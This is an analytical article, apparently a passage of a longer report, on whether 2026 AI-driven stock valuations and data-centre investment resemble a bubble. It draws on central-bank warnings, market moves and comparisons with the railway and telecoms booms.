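Micron is also an example of how high profits can make a share look cheap. The company had recently reached a market value of $1 trillion, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Four quarters of profit like the latest one would total $113 billion, so at that value the price-to-earnings ratio would be only 9. If profits fell back to the level of a year earlier, the ratio would be about 130. Memory makers' profits have collapsed before when shortages turned into gluts, so the price was low only if this shortage lasted.

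### A narrow market

In J.P. Morgan's mid-year podcast, Matejka said that the proportion of stocks beating global benchmarks over three months was the lowest on record. This can happen when the share prices of a few very large companies rise together. If AI shares make up half of an index and gain 20% while all other shares stay flat, the index rises 10% and every company outside AI falls behind it.

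A narrow market makes the whole index depend on one industry. The leading shares are not necessarily overpriced, since their profits may be growing faster too. Matejka expected other industries to start catching up and the S&P 500 to rise further in the second half of the year.

Other industries caught up in June, but partly because technology shares fell. On 23 June, a technology selloff spread around the world because of worries about "frothy valuations", according to Bloomberg's *US stocks slide, as Wall Street gets AI wake-up call* (2026). Associated Press' *US stocks end mixed, weighed down by more losses for tech giants* (2026) reported that Microsoft and other large technology companies pulled the S&P 500 down the next day, although most shares in the index rose. Over the month, information technology shares lost 7%, while health care gained 8.5% and industrial companies 7.8%.

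Chase's *Why global equities retreated in June despite gradual Middle East de-escalation* (2026) called this a "healthy rotation". That is a fair description of June, when the American market lost only 1.2% after two months of gains. But other industries could not easily make up for a bigger fall in AI shares. AI companies make up half the index, so a 20% drop in their shares would cancel out a 20% rise in everything else.

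### Cheap in March, exuberant in May

Matejka also said that JPMorgan had recommended the Magnificent 7 in March, when the group was at its cheapest in ten years. He did not say which measure he used. On 2 March, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that asset prices were high and that there was "a little more exuberance than there should be", according to Bloomberg's *Dimon Says Exuberant Market Doesn’t Match ‘Fine’ Economy* (2026).

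Dimon sounded more worried in May. He told an investment conference on 27 May that there was "a lot of exuberance out there", as there had been in 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007. Share prices fell steeply within about a year of each of those dates. Two days later he told CNBC that he thought the market was exuberant.

The two views are compatible. Matejka compared seven companies with their own past, when the war with Iran had pushed share prices down. Dimon was talking about markets as a whole, including takeovers and risky lending. The S&P 500 then gained nearly 15% in the second quarter, its best quarter in six years, so low prices in March are poor evidence that the same shares were cheap in June.

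Dimon also argued that $10 trillion to $12 trillion of government deficits over six or seven years had boosted company profits, so current profits may be an unreliable basis for valuing shares. If a fifth of a company's profit came from such a temporary boost, a share priced at 20 times earnings would cost 25 times earnings once the boost was excluded. Depreciating AI chips slowly can also lower the price-to-earnings ratio by raising reported profits.

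The hyperscalers' shares did not look cheap relative to free cash flow, which was turning negative, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management thought their valuations "better reflect the risk".

Dimon did not predict when a crash would come. He distrusts forecasts built on a single expected outcome, and he said in March that the exuberance had already lasted for years. Such warnings can be right but of little use to an investor who has to decide when to act. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and shares kept rising for more than three years.

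### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England said in its July report that AI share prices rested on forecasts of strong long-term profit growth. Those forecasts depend on companies completing their data centres, continuing to raise money, and finding customers who adopt AI quickly enough. The first two conditions are close to JPMorgan's premises about debt and the length of the cycle. Share prices therefore already reflected much of what JPMorgan predicted, and its forecast could come true without raising them further.

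The Bank thought the risk of a sharp fall in share prices was high, partly because investors were using more borrowed money. Hedge funds' balances with the banks that finance their share trading had grown by about 40% in a year, to a record. Individual investors were buying leveraged funds, which borrow to multiply the daily change in a share or index.

Leveraged share funds have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors and promises twice the market's daily return, so it holds $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving $80 of investors' money and $180 of shares. It should now hold only $160 of shares, twice the $80, so it must sell $20 of them. Such sales could worsen a selloff, but leveraged share funds in the United States held only about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, so they were unlikely to cause a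 large one by themselves.

By autumn, the Bank of England was paying more attention to debt. It counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far in 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *'Not everybody always wins'*. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread to others. But the Bank had so far found little spillover between markets, despite repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI profits. AI shares still looked expensive after their recent falls, according to 中财网's summary of the report.

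Burry, the investor who attacked the hyperscalers' depreciation, compared 2026 with the last months of the dot-com bubble and said that AI-related borrowers accounted for nearly half of investment-grade bond sales. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of investment-grade companies' total bond sales, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's figure leaves out chipmakers and data-centre operators, while Burry counted a broader group of borrowers and may have used a shorter period or only American bonds. Even so, the 8% figure suggests that "nearly half" is a poor guide to the market as a whole.

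Central banks look for events that would do serious damage even if they are fairly unlikely. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned in November about the risks if markets overvalued the returns on AI or profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He also credited AI investment with helping the British economy.

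### Railways and telecoms

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* finds that early leaders ran into trouble in nearly every past investment boom it examines. Some industries then went through years of failures and mergers, while others quickly came to depend on one dominant company. British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms in the late 1990s, two of the best-known booms, left behind networks that people needed but lost investors a great deal of money.

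The historical figures in this table are approximate. The AI figure compares about $800 billion of hyperscaler capex with US GDP of roughly $32 trillion, although the companies spend some of that money abroad.

| | British railways | US telecoms | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in a peak year | 7% of GDP in 1847 | Just over 1% of GDP in 2000 | 2.5% of GDP, and rising |
| Main funding | Shares paid for in instalments | Shares, bonds, bank loans and suppliers' credit | Companies' own cash, bonds and leases |
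| Unused capacity | Duplicate routes; a third of approved lines never built | Over 95% of fibre unlit in 2002, by one estimate | Little, because computing power was scarce |
| Result for investors | Shares fell by about two-thirds | Heavy losses and many bankruptcies | Not yet known |
| Result for users | Much faster travel | Cheap internet capacity | Much cheaper AI, so far |

A railway investor in 1845 typically paid a deposit of about a tenth of a share's price and owed the rest, which the company demanded in stages as it built the line. Many investors had signed up for more shares than they could afford and had to sell some to pay for the others, which pushed prices down further. Hyperscalers' lease commitments carry a similar danger, because the bills arrive years after the decision to build. But hyperscalers have far more income to pay them with than the railway investors had.

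The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argued in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that railway investors could have seen from reliable traffic and income figures that demand would be too low to produce the profits they expected. Passenger numbers grew quickly, but the network nearly tripled in six years, and new lines competed with old ones. The same comparison for AI is between what customers pay now and the amount needed by 2030, which is roughly nine times as much.

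Telecoms companies made a different mistake about demand. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and prices collapsed when they all reached the market at about the same time. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the much larger WorldCom followed in July.

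The share of unlit fibre overstates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so it made sense to lay many spare strands and connect the equipment later. Other companies then bought the networks cheaply and used them for decades. An AI bust would leave less behind, because more than half of JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion would go on chips and essential hardware, much of it short-lived.

### Why profitable builders can still overbuild

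The companies building AI are very profitable, which makes them less likely to go bankrupt. But their profits are much weaker evidence that new data centres will earn back their cost, so they don't rule out a bubble.

Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and spends $100 billion a year on data centres for five years. Its investors want a 10% return, but the data centres earn only 2% after all costs, including depreciation. The company's profit still rises, from $100 billion to $110 billion, and it can easily pay its lenders. But the extra $10 billion a year is worth only $100 billion to an investor who wants 10%, so the shareholders have lost $400 billion of the $500 billion they spent.

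A company with no advertising business would probably have run out of money much earlier and stopped building. This is why J.P. Morgan Asset Management calls the builders' strength "a double-edged sword". It protects the boom from the defaults that ended earlier ones, but may also let companies overinvest for much longer.

A company whose data centres earn a good return can still be a bad investment for someone who pays too much for its shares. If investors have priced the shares on the expectation that new data centres will return 20%, and they return 10%, the share price can fall sharply even though every project is profitable.

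The best reply is evidence of demand, rather than profits from older businesses. Computing power was scarce in 2026. Bassi linked the spring rally in AI shares to strong demand for computing after Anthropic released its Mythos model, and described a bottleneck in semiconductors. Amazon was filling new capacity almost as fast as it could install it. Many data-centre developers sign a tenant before they borrow, as at Beacon Point, whereas the telecoms companies laid much of their fibre before they had customers for it.

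This is a serious argument, and the rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue strengthens it. AI companies have sales as evidence of demand, while the telecoms companies relied on a false figure for traffic. But a shortage shows only that customers want today's capacity at today's prices. JPMorgan expects builders to add another 151 gigawatts by 2031, and many customers may want that much computing only if prices fall sharply.

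Leases also protect the landlord more than the industry. If Oracle rents a campus for OpenAI and OpenAI's sales disappoint, Oracle still has to pay the landlord. Telecoms companies had advance contracts too. Global Crossing sold other carriers long-term rights to use its network, sometimes buying similar rights from them in return. Those contracts were weak evidence of demand because the buyers were in the same business and faced the same glut.

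The builders' finances are the strongest part of the reply. Chase (2025) saw no signs of an AI investment bubble that September, citing "measured capex" and low debt at every major hyperscaler except Oracle. The hyperscalers' capex now takes essentially all of their operating cash flow, but their debt is still low compared with earnings. A chain of bankruptcies like the one in 2002 is therefore unlikely among them, though easier to imagine among the neoclouds.

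### Share prices since June

The worst day for AI shares between June and early December was 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, in which voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, at least 10% below its recent peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The semiconductor index fell as much as 11.2% to its lowest level in more than six months (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*), and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

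Investors feared that companies would build too little, the opposite of the usual fear about a bubble. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expected capex growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). He still thought that large technology companies would easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Chipmakers' shares fell so far because investors had priced in years of fast growth and would be disappointed by a plateau, even at a very high level.

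AI shares had recovered some of their losses by the start of December. The S&P 500 closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The index barely moved the next day, when investors switched from technology into health care and other cheaper industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

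On 4 December, investors reacted to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was falling behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), though Nvidia was also under scrutiny because some of its most advanced chips had reached China. The S&P 500 lost about 1.5%, even though more of its shares rose than fell. It closed at 7,297.07, according to ABC Bourse's *USA* (2026), slightly below its level on 25 June, the day after JPMorgan released its mid-year outlook.

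Matejka's forecast of further gains had therefore not come true by early December. Company profits had grown since June, so shares were probably cheaper relative to earnings than they had been then. But government bond yields had also risen, with the ten-year US yield at about 5%. On the Bank of England's measure, which compares shares with bonds, higher yields would offset at least part of the fall in valuations.
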